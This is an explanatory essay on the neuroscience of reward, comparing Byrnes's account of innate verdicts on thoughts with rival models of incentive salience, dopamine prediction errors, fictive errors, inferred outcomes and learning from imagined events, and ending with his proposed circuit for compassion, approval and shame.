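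Other rats had received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, in earlier sessions with no lever or chain. In the same test, these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Psychologists use the term incentive learning for this need to experience an outcome in the new state before changing how hard to work for it. The same is true when an outcome gets worse. Rats that had worked for sugar water and then acquired an aversion to it kept pressing the lever until they tasted the sugar water again.

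When Shipley and Colwill repeated the thirst experiment in 1996, their rats favoured the sugar-water lever without having drunk sugar water while thirsty. Shipley and Colwill had used a weaker solution, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted theirs. They suggest that weak sugar water tastes like plain water, which rats drink when thirsty all their lives. If so, the rats had done their incentive learning before the experiment began.

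Robinson and Berridge attribute the difference from their own result to the kind of learning involved. Their lever was a Pavlovian cue, which comes before an outcome whatever the animal does. Pressing a lever for sugar water is instrumental, because the action produces the outcome. On their view, a sudden change in the body can transform a distinctive Pavlovian cue, while an instrumental decision relies on memories of how good the outcome was.

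Byrnes thinks the more important difference is how soon the outcome follows. The salt lever stayed out for 8 seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew. Balleine and Dickinson's rats had to press a lever, walk to a tray and open a flap before they could drink.

On Byrnes's account, a change in the body can affect behaviour in two ways. First, the valence guess changes if its predictor has learned what the outcome is worth in that state, as it had in rats that had experienced sugar water when thirsty. Second, the Steering Subsystem can override the guess while the forecasts of tastes and bodily reactions stay the same. Rats with no relevant experience could change their behaviour only through an override. Byrnes limits overrides to the near future because he thinks these forecasts fade when even a few seconds or a few distractions separate a thought from its outcome. The thirsty rat's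 cortex can foresee sugar water and its innate circuits would favour a drink, but at the lever the forecast is too weak to connect the cortex's prediction to those circuits.

Balleine's first study, in 1992, provides some evidence for this. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when full, but did not open the flap to the food. Rats trained while not hungry pressed slowly when later tested hungry, but opened the flap often. Flap opening therefore changed immediately with the rat's state, while lever pressing did not. The flap may have smelled of food, but a more systematic study in 1995 found that earlier tasting mattered more for actions further from the food. A defender of Robinson and Berridge could still say that going to a food tray is largely a Pavlovian response.

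Dickinson has described a human case, his own. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt nausea only when he was close enough to see it, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. Byrnes takes this to show that the prediction of nausea was too weak to register at a distance, but in January 2026 Byrnes conceded that he had oversimplified. After gagging, even the thought of distant watermelon would presumably make a person feel sick, so some predictions of bodily reactions do have an effect well in advance, at least in people.

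A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas is a harder case for his account. Rats had access to salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For half the rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, while the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the other half, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. The researchers later made the rats short of sodium and tested them with the lever disconnected and the doors shut. The rats immediately pressed more, even though the drinks had been a short walk from the lever. But the rats whose pressing had only ever produced plain water pressed as much as the others.

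Byrnes infers that the prediction of salt had become attached to the cage rather than to the lever. Being in the cage then made whatever the rat thought of doing seem more worthwhile, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. This explains why the two groups did not differ, and why rats that had tasted more salt during training pressed more. It also shows how freely someone using the model can attach a prediction to one part of a situation or another after the result is known.

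### Two rival accounts

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the salt experiment without a new definition of reward. A model-free system stores how good a cue has turned out to be, while a model-based system represents what the cue leads to and works out a value when it needs one. Dayan and Berridge argue that Pavlovian learning, which researchers had usually taken to be model-free, can be model-based. On their view, the lever reminds the rat of the taste of salt, not just of something bad, and the rat's current state determines what that taste is worth.

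Looking ahead is not enough by itself, because the rat remembers intense salt only as disgusting. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the missing step may be Pavlov's stimulus substitution, in which a cue comes to activate some of the brain's sensory regions for the outcome. The rat could then respond to a lever that predicts salt partly as it would to salt on its tongue, without mistaking the lever for salt.

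Dayan and Berridge's account is very close to Byrnes's, since both combine a prediction of a particular taste with the current need for it. Byrnes objects to using the word "model" for both the cortex's learned picture of the world and an innate rule that salt is good when the body is short of it. Dayan and Berridge also treat the result of the calculation as a value, a prediction of how good the salt will be, while Byrnes treats it as a verdict that also trains the valence guess, as reward would.

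After long training, some cues and actions keep their appeal even when the outcome has become worthless. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the prediction may broaden from a particular food to "tasty food", so an aversion to the particular food no longer affects it. Byrnes instead thinks value can become attached to the action itself, which the animal then performs without thinking of the outcome.

The gain model of Zhang and colleagues adjusts a learned value at the moment the cue appears. Its origins, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), lie in the work of two psychologists. Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that cues acquire some of the motivating power of the rewards they predict, and Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that this power depends on the animal's present state. The model calculates what its makers call incentive salience, the pull a cue exerts:

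Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward the animal has learned to associate with the cue, V(s′) is the stored value of what follows, and κ is a positive number that depends on the state of the body. When the body is in the same state as during training, κ = 1, so log κ = 0 and the pull equals the learned value. For a salt lever with r = −0.9 and V(s′) = 0, raising κ to about 6 gives log κ = 1.8 and a pull of +0.9. When the change does not reverse the sign of the reward, as when hunger makes food more attractive, Zhang and colleagues multiply r by κ instead of adding log κ.

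The number −0.9 does not link the lever to salt. The model gives each appetite its own κ and applies it to the cues for the relevant reward, so the brain must also have learned which cue goes with which outcome. Zhang and colleagues assume this learning, but they list how each κ is matched to the right target as an unsolved problem. Once the model includes a learned link from lever to salt, it differs much less from a system in which fixed circuits evaluate a forecast.

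The gain model also predicts a stronger response to nearby outcomes, because κ acts on r and not on V(s′). In one of the laboratory's experiments, rats learned that one cue was followed by a second cue and then by sugar. After doses of amphetamine, neurons in the ventral pallidum responded relatively more to the second cue, without any new training. A stronger response to nearby outcomes therefore does not favour Byrnes's model over the gain model.

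### Observations that would separate the accounts

An experimenter could train rats with three levers that predict weak, medium and very strong salt. As with cake and dry bread for a nauseous animal, addition preserves the order of the options and multiplication reverses it:

| Lever | Learned value | Gain model, log κ = 1.8 | Predicted salt × need of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak salt | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
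| Medium salt | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Very strong salt | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues chose addition because they doubted that rankings completely reverse in practice. If depleted rats preferred the lever for the strongest salt, that would be evidence against the additive model. If they preferred the lever for the weakest, Byrnes could still reply that the innate rule favours moderate salt, since he does not commit to multiplication.

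Another test could show whether the animal learns from the new verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe a "firewall" between motivation and learning, so that a change in appetite can alter how strongly a cue attracts the animal without changing the cue's stored value. On Byrnes's account, each positive verdict should raise the valence guess, even if no salt arrives. Suppose depleted rats see the salt lever ten times without tasting anything, and then recover. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a verdict of +0.9 each time, the guess would rise from −0.9 to about +0.71. With a firewall, it would only fade to about −0.10, as it would in rats that saw the lever ten times without being depleted.

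Robinson and Berridge's experiment cannot settle this, because the rats tasted the salt as pleasant later on the test day, and that experience could have changed their stored values on any of these accounts. Even in an experiment without this problem, the effect could be hidden after recovery if the valence guess learned separate values for the depleted and normal states. If the effect did appear, it would count against the firewall but not against Dayan and Berridge's account, which allows model-based predictions to train stored values.

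An experimenter could test Byrnes's emphasis on timing with a single lever that squirts salt into the rat's mouth as soon as the rat pushes it left, and something else when the rat pushes it right. The lever might attract the rat as a Pavlovian cue, but that attraction would not determine which way the rat pushed. If salt-depleted rats pushed left before tasting the salt again, how soon the salt follows the push would matter more than whether the learning is Pavlovian or instrumental. If they needed to taste it first, Byrnes's explanation of the thirst experiments would be much less convincing.

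None of these tests would show where the brain combines the prediction with the body's current need. Aldosterone, a hormone that rises when the body is short of sodium, acts on cells in the central amygdala as well as the brainstem, so part of this process might take place in the Learning Subsystem.

The accounts also differ over whether the cue must be present. Zhang and colleagues treat its physical presence as crucial and point out that the extra motivation disappears almost as soon as the cue does, even though the drug or appetite that strengthened the motivation persists. In Byrnes's account, a thought of salt can be enough, provided it produces a strong forecast. In every experiment described here, the researchers supplied a lever, a tone, a flavour or a familiar cage, so none of the experiments shows whether an animal gets the same reward from an outcome it only imagines.

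## Dopamine and striatal responses to imagined and forgone outcomes

Researchers have also studied how the brain responds to outcomes that never happen or that the animal has to infer. Four terms in this research are easy to confuse, and the example of one investor can illustrate all four.

If an investor pictures her shares doubling, with no reason to expect it, the doubling is an imagined outcome. An inferred outcome is one she expects because of other things she knows. For example, if she knows that a chipmaker supplies a phone company and reads that the phone company's sales have soared, she may expect the chipmaker's shares to rise, even though she has never seen one company's success followed by the other's. A counterfactual outcome is what another choice would have brought. If she put £25 into a share and later sees its price, she can work out what £100 would have earned. The fictive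 error is the difference between that outcome and what she received.

Only the first of these needs no evidence from outside her head. Most of the experiments concern the other three.

### Gains that a bigger bet would have brought

Lohrenz and colleagues (2007), in *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task*, scanned the brains of 54 people playing an investment game. In each round, the player saw how a market had moved so far, chose what share of their money to invest, and then saw the next price. Montague, Kishida and colleagues (2016), in *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring*, give a simple formula for the fictive error in a game of this kind. If b is the fraction invested and r is the fractional change in price, the player gains br, and would have gained r by investing everything. The fictive error is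 therefore

r − br = r(1 − b)

A player who invests a quarter of their money before a 10 per cent rise gains 2.5 per cent and misses another 7.5 per cent. If the market falls by 10 per cent instead, the player loses 2.5 per cent, and the fictive error is −0.075 because a full investment would have lost another 7.5 per cent.

Fictive errors strongly predicted how Lohrenz's players changed their next investment and correlated with brain-scan signals in regions that receive dopamine. But the scanner measures blood oxygen, which changes with many kinds of neural activity, so a signal from the striatum could reflect input from the cortex as easily as a burst of dopamine.

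The fictive error is also a poor test of Byrnes's claim, because both the price and the investment are on the screen. An engineer could write r(1 − b) into a state-based reward without knowing the player's thoughts.

Two later experiments with the game come closer to varying the thoughts alone. In *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2013), players saw a partner's investment after learning their own result. The partner's choice had no effect on their winnings, but the comparison still influenced their next investment and correlated with a scan signal in the striatum. Neither effect appeared when the partner was a computer investing at random. In *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals*, Gu, Kirk and colleagues (2013) asked players to use reappraisal, deliberately thinking about a situation differently. Reappraisal weakened the influence of fictive errors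 on investment but did not change that of ordinary reward prediction errors.

So what a player believes or tells themselves can change how much a forgone gain matters. The reward itself may change, or the player may make less use of an unchanged signal. The second explanation is plausible because Chiu, Lohrenz and Montague (2008), in *Smokers' brains compute, but ignore, a fictive error signal*, found that smokers' brains produced the signal but their choices didn't follow it.

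Recordings from monkeys avoid the ambiguity of scans. In *Fictive reward signals in the anterior cingulate cortex*, Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2009) recorded from single neurons in this region, which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes and monitors the results of actions. After each choice, the monkeys saw what rewards the other options would have given, and they adjusted their later choices accordingly. The neurons responded to these forgone rewards in the same way as to rewards the monkeys received. However, the anterior cingulate is part of the cortex, and every theory discussed here allows the cortex to represent a reward the animal did not get.

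### Dopamine measured in the human striatum

Kishida and colleagues (2016), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, measured dopamine itself in 17 people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. An electrode in the striatum tracked dopamine over fractions of a second while the participants played the investment game. The dopamine signal matched a combination of the reward prediction error and the fictive error, rather than the reward prediction error alone, which the team had expected from animal research.

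Montague and colleagues describe the combination as the first minus the second. If the player expects to break even on average and the two parts have equal weight, both of which are simplifications, the signal is br − r(1 − b):

| Share invested | Market | Gain or loss | Fictive error | Gain minus fictive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | up 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 25% | up 10% | 0.025 | 0.075 | −0.05 |
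| 25% | down 10% | −0.025 | −0.075 | 0.05 |
| 90% | down 10% | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

Dopamine falls when the player wins money in the second row and rises when the player loses money in the third. Many people would recognise these responses as regret and relief, and Kishida and colleagues noticed the resemblance. It might suggest, perhaps wrongly, that the brain's reward calculation includes a judgement about what might have been.

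Drawing that conclusion requires knowing where the extra dopamine signal came from. Montague and colleagues list three possibilities. Ordinary dopamine neurons may carry both errors, which went unnoticed because earlier animal experiments did not vary forgone gains in this way. An undiscovered group of dopamine neurons may carry the fictive error. Or the signal may come from neurons that normally release serotonin, another chemical messenger, since their endings can also take up and release dopamine. They do this under treatment with L-dopa, the standard drug for Parkinson's disease, so the third possibility is hard to dismiss in these patients. If it is correct, the level of dopamine in the striatum partly reflects the activity of serotonin neurons.

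Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Subsecond fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, later made similar measurements in patients undergoing surgery for deep brain stimulation. They report that human dopamine release carries prediction errors for both rewards and punishments. This supports the usual theory in people, but their task was not the investment game, so the study is not a replication of the fictive signal.

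The human dopamine recordings also give a reason for caution about brain scans. Scan studies had suggested that the human striatum tracks reward prediction errors, but when Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine there, the prediction error alone did not account for it. *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum* (Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague, 2016) directly compared dopamine with BOLD, the blood-oxygen signal measured by scans, but in separate groups of people. Until someone records both signals in the same people, a scan that shows the striatum responding to an imagined or forgone reward is only indirect evidence about dopamine.

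### Cues whose value rats had to infer

In an experiment on inferred outcomes, the animal has to combine two things it learned separately. The standard method is sensory preconditioning. A rat first hears sound A followed by sound B, with no food. Later it learns that B predicts food. The experimenter then plays A alone. If the rat runs to the food cup, it must have linked A to food through B, because A was never followed by food.

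Stored values alone would not produce this behaviour. While the rat hears A followed by B, neither sound has any value, so the prediction error is zero and V(A) stays at zero. Training then raises V(B) to, say, 1, but V(A) does not change because A is absent. In the test, a learner that uses only stored values has no error at A. A learner that also remembers that B follows A can forecast food, and if its forecast is 0.8, the error at A is δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8.

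In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) recorded from the VTA of 14 rats in this task. A second pair of sounds, C and D, served as a control, and D never led to food. In the final test, the rats went to the food cup more during A than during C. The researchers classed 52 of the 102 neurons recorded that day as probable dopamine neurons because of their brief bursts. These neurons fired more to B than to D, and more to A than to C. Neurons that responded more to B also tended to respond more to A, with a correlation of 0.63.

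The classification is a weak point, because only four neurons met the older standard for identifying dopamine cells by the shape of their spikes. Still, if most of the 52 were dopamine neurons, they had access to a prediction the rat had inferred from its knowledge of the sounds. Sadacca and colleagues conclude that dopamine neurons use more information than standard temporal-difference models allow.

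Critics suggested that A might instead have acquired a stored value while it was absent, because B reminded the rat of A as B came to predict food. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested this by checking whether rats would work to hear the sound. Animals normally work for a cue that has its own value even if no food follows, an effect called conditioned reinforcement. The rats worked for a sound that had come before food and for one that had come before an already valuable sound, but not for a preconditioned sound like A.

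This supports the view that the rats inferred A's value at the time of the test. It also poses a problem for Byrnes. If a learned forecast of food is enough to produce reward, a sound that makes the rat expect food should itself be rewarding. He could answer that the food was too far in the future. The sounds in these tasks last about ten seconds each, so the food associated with A is well beyond the few seconds in which he expects forecasts of taste to affect the verdict. But this answer does not explain the burst at A. In both his model and the textbook one, a positive dopamine signal at A should reinforce whatever the rat did to turn A on.

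One explanation is that a burst of dopamine doesn't always add value to a cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports that when researchers switched on dopamine neurons as a rat learned about a cue, the rat went to the food cup more during that cue but would not work to obtain the cue. In a stricter test, the researchers used the fact that too many pairings of two sounds, A and B, weaken the rat's later response to A. If extra dopamine added value to the sounds, it should have strengthened that response. Instead, the response weakened after fewer pairings, as though the dopamine had only sped up learning of the sequence.

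*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) shows that dopamine in the striatum of 14 rats responded to errors in predicting neutral sounds. A fluorescent sensor tracked the dopamine during the first stage of preconditioning, before any food had appeared. Dopamine rose at the start of every sound, and the rises shrank over 12 presentations. Novelty alone could explain that pattern, but the size of the response also depended on whether an earlier sound had made the new one predictable.

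Dopamine could therefore rise when a person imagines a meal just because the thought was unexpected, even if it brought no reward and did not increase predicted reward.

### What the orbitofrontal cortex contributes

The inference from A to food seems to use the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference* (2018) describes recordings from this area in 21 rats learning the same kind of task, and finds that neurons there represent the links between the sounds.

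A 2011 experiment showed how this area affects dopamine. Researchers damaged it on one side of the brain in seven rats and recorded probable dopamine neurons on the same side. Six other rats had sham operations. Each trial began with one of three smells, which told the rat that sugar water was available at the left well, at the right well, or at whichever it chose. From time to time the researchers changed which well gave its reward sooner or gave more of it. The rats could behave normally using the undamaged side of the brain, so different behaviour did not explain any difference in firing.

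Neurons in the sham-operated rats showed the usual prediction errors. On the damaged side, the response to unexpected rewards was weaker and hardly changed with experience, and no neuron paused significantly when a reward was missing.

The details don't fit the obvious interpretation, which is that the orbitofrontal cortex signals to dopamine neurons how much reward to expect. When the smell indicated which well the rat should go to, dopamine neurons on the damaged side still fired more for the better well, although the difference was smaller than normal. Their firing didn't differ between the wells only when the rat was free to choose. On those trials the smell was always the same, so only the rat's intention distinguished a trip to the better well from a trip to the worse one.

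A computer model reproduced this pattern when the researchers removed information about the intended choice and left the rest of the value system intact. To see why, suppose the better well is worth 0.9, the worse one is worth 0.3, and the rat picks the better one two-thirds of the time. A learner that ignores its intended choice predicts 0.7 on every free trial, whereas one that uses it can revise that prediction to 0.9 or 0.3 as soon as it decides, which gives an error of 0.2 or −0.4 before it reaches either well.

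This is some of the best evidence that an animal's thoughts affect its dopamine. In the sham-operated rats, firing began to differ according to the coming choice before they reached a well. This difference supports Byrnes's premise that the brain evaluates thoughts, including plans, as well as sights and sounds. But the model that fits the data uses the textbook prediction error. It includes the intention in the state, as Sutton and Barto's textbook permits, and its reward is still the sugar water.

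The experiment also suggests that the signal takes an indirect path. In anaesthetised rats, electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex suppressed 11 of 15 probable dopamine neurons. Fibres leaving the cortex are excitatory, so something in between must turn excitation into inhibition. The ventral striatum, the habenula pathway and local cells in the VTA could each do this.

*Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) reports that the hippocampus also affects the firing of dopamine neurons. After damage to the ventral striatum, dopamine neurons still signalled errors in the number of rewards but not in their timing. Several regions evidently contribute to the prediction that reaches dopamine neurons, so silencing one may remove only part of it.

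### Attitudes changed by imagining

In all of these experiments, the participant or animal had just seen, heard or smelled something relevant. In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) asked whether people can learn from events they only imagine.

Participants listed people they liked, people they disliked and places they knew, and rated each from 1 to 9. The researchers paired places that a participant felt neutral about with liked or disliked people. The participant repeatedly imagined meeting each person at the paired place, then rated everything again. Ratings rose more for places paired with liked people than for places paired with disliked people. The scanning part of the study kept only 18 of its 30 participants, but a pre-registered replication with another 30 people found the same difference. In the replication,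 liked and disliked people were equally familiar, so familiarity cannot explain the difference.

Ratings of places also rose after imagined meetings there with disliked people, but by less. Perhaps picturing any place repeatedly makes it more appealing, and the unpleasant company reduced that effect. The evidence is therefore clearer for learning from pleasant imagined events than from unpleasant ones.

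During the imagined meetings, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was more active when the participant liked the person more. That activity also predicted how much the participant's opinion of the place would improve. Benoit and colleagues conclude that value passes from the person to the place. They did not measure dopamine.

Nothing in the outside world made these places better, as Byrnes would expect, but the result can be explained without his theory. Suppose a friend has a stored value of 0.8 and a lift lobby has a value of 0. Imagining the lobby and then the friend gives δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1 and zero reward throughout, the lobby's value rises to 0.08 after one imagined meeting and to about 0.33 after five. Engineers have trained machines on simulated experience in this way since the early 1990s.

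### Why these results leave the theory open

An improved forecast is enough to produce a positive error, as at the rat's corner in the maze, and this explains nearly all the evidence. Sound A improves the forecast through inference, a decision improves it by determining which well comes next, and an imagined friend improves it through memory. These experiments show that dopamine neurons, or regions connected with them, have access to forecasts based on a model of the world, but not that the brain computes reward itself from those forecasts.

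The ordinary temporal-difference error can explain even effects that look subjective. In *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* (2020), mice made perceptual and value-based decisions, and their dopamine activity varied with their apparent confidence. The researchers could explain this without adding confidence to the theory, because a mouse that is more likely to be right can expect more reward, so the temporal-difference error already varies with confidence.

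The fictive error in human dopamine is the main exception. A missed gain does not necessarily change how much the player expects from the next round, so it is harder to treat as a better or worse forecast. If dopamine neurons do signal this error, the brain may be using a reward that includes regret, though that reward could still depend only on the investment and the price.

A more serious difficulty comes from models that give the brain two forecasts. In one recent model, V is a stored value that changes slowly, and M is a value that the frontal cortex infers quickly from its map of the world. Both contribute to the new estimate, but only the stored value is subtracted:

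δ = r + γ[kM(s′) + (1 − k)V(s′)] − V(s)

The number k sets the weight of the inferred value. This model explains why dopamine often climbs steadily as a rat or mouse approaches a known goal, which a single accurate forecast would not produce. The animal quickly infers that reward is ahead, but V takes many trips to catch up, and errors stay positive until it does. In mice running along a track between two rewards, the climb did shrink over long training, and it returned when the researchers swapped the rewards.

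The part in square brackets has the same form as the formula used earlier to illustrate Byrnes's verdict, v = (1 − k)g + k(h − n)s. In both, the brain mixes a stored guess with a fresh assessment and then corrects the guess towards the mixture. With suitable numbers, the two formulas would produce identical dopamine signals, but their fresh assessments differ in kind. M is a forecast, which the animal will revise if it proves wrong. Byrnes's second term applies an innate rule to a forecast of taste, and disappointment can change only the forecast.

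### What a stronger result would look like

Experimenters could start by measuring the response over a whole cycle of thought instead of only the first burst. Suppose someone thinks about a bus, then about cake, then about the bus again. The stored values are 0 for the bus and 0.8 for the cake. With γ = 1 and no learning, the ordinary prediction errors are 0.8 on the way to cake and −0.8 on the way back. They cancel, as they did when the rat in the maze stepped back from the corner. If the thought of cake brought a reward of 0.2, the errors would be 1.0 and −0.8, leaving a total of 0.2.

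A positive total over a closed cycle would rule out a single consistent forecast with no reward. That total is difficult to measure because a dopamine neuron that fires only a few times per second can speed up much more than it can slow down. Adding its bursts and pauses would therefore give a positive total even where the true errors cancel. The cycle would also have to include a thought whose verdict differs from its stored value, since on Byrnes's account the reward disappears once the stored value matches the verdict. The two-forecast model would also give a positive total whenever M is higher than V.

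A better experiment would combine the salt method with an artificially triggered memory. Rats could learn that a sound predicts disgustingly salty water while the experimenter labels the brain cells that respond to the sound with a light-sensitive protein. After the rats become short of sodium for the first time, the experimenter would put each one in a silent, unfamiliar cage and activate those cells with light whenever the rat entered one corner. No lever, sound or taste would be present. Because the memory's stored value is negative, a rat relying only on stored values should avoid the corner. If the rat instead kept returning to the corner, and still preferred it the next day with the light off, it would have learned from something close to a thought of salt.

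That result would still fit a planner in the frontal cortex that takes the body's need for salt into account. To separate the two accounts, the experimenter would block the fibres from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons in some rats, and the fibres from the hypothalamus to the dopamine neurons in others. The hypothalamus would still have to be able to signal the shortage to the cortex. If the rats with blocked frontal fibres learned to prefer the corner but those with blocked hypothalamic fibres did not, it would be much harder to maintain that dopamine only reflected a better forecast.

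## How reward could attach to abstract and social thoughts

The tongue can detect salt, and animals have an innate appetite for it. People also find thoughts pleasant or painful when no taste or bodily need is involved. In one of Byrnes's examples, Jun tells someone that Xiu thinks they are cute. If Jun had named Fang instead, the listener might have reacted very differently, even though the two sentences sound much the same and no brainstem detector could tell them apart.

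Byrnes calls this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Fixed circuits have the same difficulty with debt. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his 2022 series, he only indicated what kind of algorithm might solve it. He made a fuller proposal in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), partly because he hoped engineers could one day give machines similar drives.

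### From a detector of people to an echo of their feelings

Nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from everything else, for example by mating, fighting or huddling with them. Byrnes infers that the brainstem has innate detectors for their presence. In humans, these would respond to faces, voices and human gait. He proposes that they all trigger a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, labelled "thinking of a conspecific" (for humans, another person). His best guess for its location is the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus.

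Short-term predictors then learn which thoughts tend to accompany the person signal. With enough experience, the thought of an absent friend can switch that signal on, just as hearing that a spider is nearby can make someone jumpy.

The predictors have to learn from thoughts about what triggered the reaction. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. If the brain linked its alarm to whatever thought was present, the person would learn to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the spider detector also captures attention, so the cortex drops the daydream and represents the spider before much learning takes place. He adds that a predictor of this kind learns only while the person is attending to what they see, though it still makes predictions during memory and imagination.

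If predictors do not learn during imagination, someone can think about a spider hidden under the bed any number of times without becoming less afraid of it. This helps address the earlier doubt that repeated false alarms might gradually weaken the forecast. Looking under the bed and finding nothing could still lower it.

The Steering Subsystem also needs information about how the other person feels. Byrnes suggests that it reuses the predictors a person has for their own feelings. Normally, the cortex's representation of feelings has to agree with signals from the body. He proposes that when the person signal comes on, attention to those bodily signals lapses for a fraction of a second. The representation can then settle into whatever best fits the rest of the current thought, which is about the other person.

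His example is an employee with a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor of bodily arousal, probably in the amygdala, uses what the employee sees and learns that Zoe's arrival means stress. Another, perhaps in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, uses the representation of feelings. It learns only while the employee is attending to their own body, so it learns only that feeling tense goes with being tense. When that attention lapses, it responds to how tense Zoe seems. The Steering Subsystem therefore receives separate forecasts of how the meeting affects the employee and how Zoe feels.

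This echo is much less than everyday empathy, and Byrnes allows that it may be only a learned association between Zoe and stress. It also conveys only feelings. An employee can work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but that information is useless to innate circuits. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think.

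### One rule for compassion, spite and approval

A fixed circuit can combine these signals without any concept of Zoe. Byrnes gives it two more inputs. One runs from enemy to friend, and the other is the burst of arousal on noticing someone, which reflects how much is at stake. He draws the circuit as a diagram, but a simple formula can illustrate it:

r = m · f · a · q

Here m is 1 when the person signal is on and 0 when it is off, f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and a is arousal from 0 to 1. The echo, q, is the other person's apparent feeling, from −1 for displeasure to +1 for pleasure. In the table, m = 1 and each person seems upset, with q = −0.8.

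| Person | f | a | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, on good terms | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.36 |
| Neighbour, on equally good terms | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.08 |
| Rival | −0.5 | 0.9 | +0.36 |

The same rule produces compassion for the boss and spite towards the rival. Byrnes leaves the calculation of f mostly to other innate circuits, though he suggests that someone who brings food to a hungry person would tend to become that person's friend.

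He is much less sure of this rule than of its components. He considers the innate detectors and learned predictors "rock-solid", feels fairly confident about the lapse in attention, and calls the compassion and spite circuit oversimplified at best. Nobody has identified the cells that would set f. He is still revising the proposal and posted a third version as a preprint in May 2026.

Byrnes derives the wish for admiration from the rule, although the rule contains nothing about a person's own reputation. He expects the circuit to respond especially strongly to eye contact, or when someone walks up and says "hey". At those moments, the other person is usually thinking about the person they are facing. The circuit therefore mostly rewards Zoe's pleasure at dealing with her employee, and the employee comes to want her good opinion. *Social drives 1* (2025) calls this "Approval Reward" and distinguishes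 it from "Sympathy Reward", which comes from a friend's happiness or suffering in general.

Even if one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for admiration, some people care greatly about admiration and little about others' welfare. Byrnes attributes this to differences in what triggers the circuit. Someone who hardly notices a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to want admiration. He predicts that people with generally low arousal will tend to care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do, but he has not tested this.

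### Pride, norms and self-image

Once learned predictors can switch on the person signal, an imagined audience can also produce the reward. Someone wearing baggy jeans can briefly picture how friends who like baggy jeans would react, and on Byrnes's account this immediately brings a faint version of the reward. He identifies this with pride, and guesses that a typical person may do it thousands of times a day without noticing.

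He explains norm-following the same way. A 13-year-old copies the 17-year-olds whose approval matters and ignores the 40-year-olds. The imagined audience may also affect which desires people regard as their own. Someone whose friends praise solitary walks and mock reading may come to regard the desire to walk as their own and the desire to read as an urge they give in to.

One reader objected that approval could explain why people obey norms but not how they began punishing others for breaking them, since punishment wins approval only where people already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with those who make their lives worse. Observers learn that anger shows what a person cares about, and people can later display anger to show support for a norm. The reader found this plausible, but the explanation depends on how f changes during a quarrel, which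 Byrnes has not worked out in detail.

### Shame over an act nobody saw

Suppose a runner takes a shortcut through some trees in her club's race. Nobody sees her, and she finishes last anyway, so nobody loses a place. That night she remembers it and feels ashamed, even though no outside event has punished her.

Byrnes's mechanism could produce the punishment as follows. The memory leads her to imagine her coach watching. He is miles away, but a learned predictor switches on the person signal, so m = 1. Her attention to her own body lapses, and the representation of feelings settles on disappointment, which she associates with the coach seeing someone cheat. The predictor converts this into displeasure, say q = −0.6. She likes the coach (f = 0.8) and his opinion matters to her (a = 0.7), so the reward is 0.8 × 0.7 × (−0.6), or about −0.34. This lowers the valence guess for taking short cuts,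 which makes her less likely to take one next year.

Byrnes expects some such effect, though perhaps a very small one, even when a person is certain that nobody will ever find out. He compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider cannot get out does not immediately remove the person's anxiety.

One difficulty is that a negative verdict should make the cortex drop the thought, so the runner should stop imagining the coach almost at once. *Social drives 1* acknowledges a similar problem with compassion, since the easiest way to escape the sight of a suffering friend is to look away. Byrnes answers in part that anxiety can keep a person's attention on an unpleasant subject against their wishes. This could also explain why the runner lies awake.

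This account also conflicts with Byrnes's explanation of the thirst experiments. He proposed that forecasts of innate reactions fade when an outcome is more than a few seconds away, but the coach's disappointment will never happen. He could reply that the runner imagines it as happening now, or that people sustain such forecasts better than rats do. If neither is true, the fixed circuits would return the stored valence guess, and her shame would be learned value rather than reward.

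### Credit for someone else's proof

Byrnes also considers a mathematician who secretly receives a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, and can publish it as her own. If applause were the only reward and the secret were safe, she should be delighted to take the credit. Byrnes thinks some people would accept, but that many would not want admiration they had not earned.

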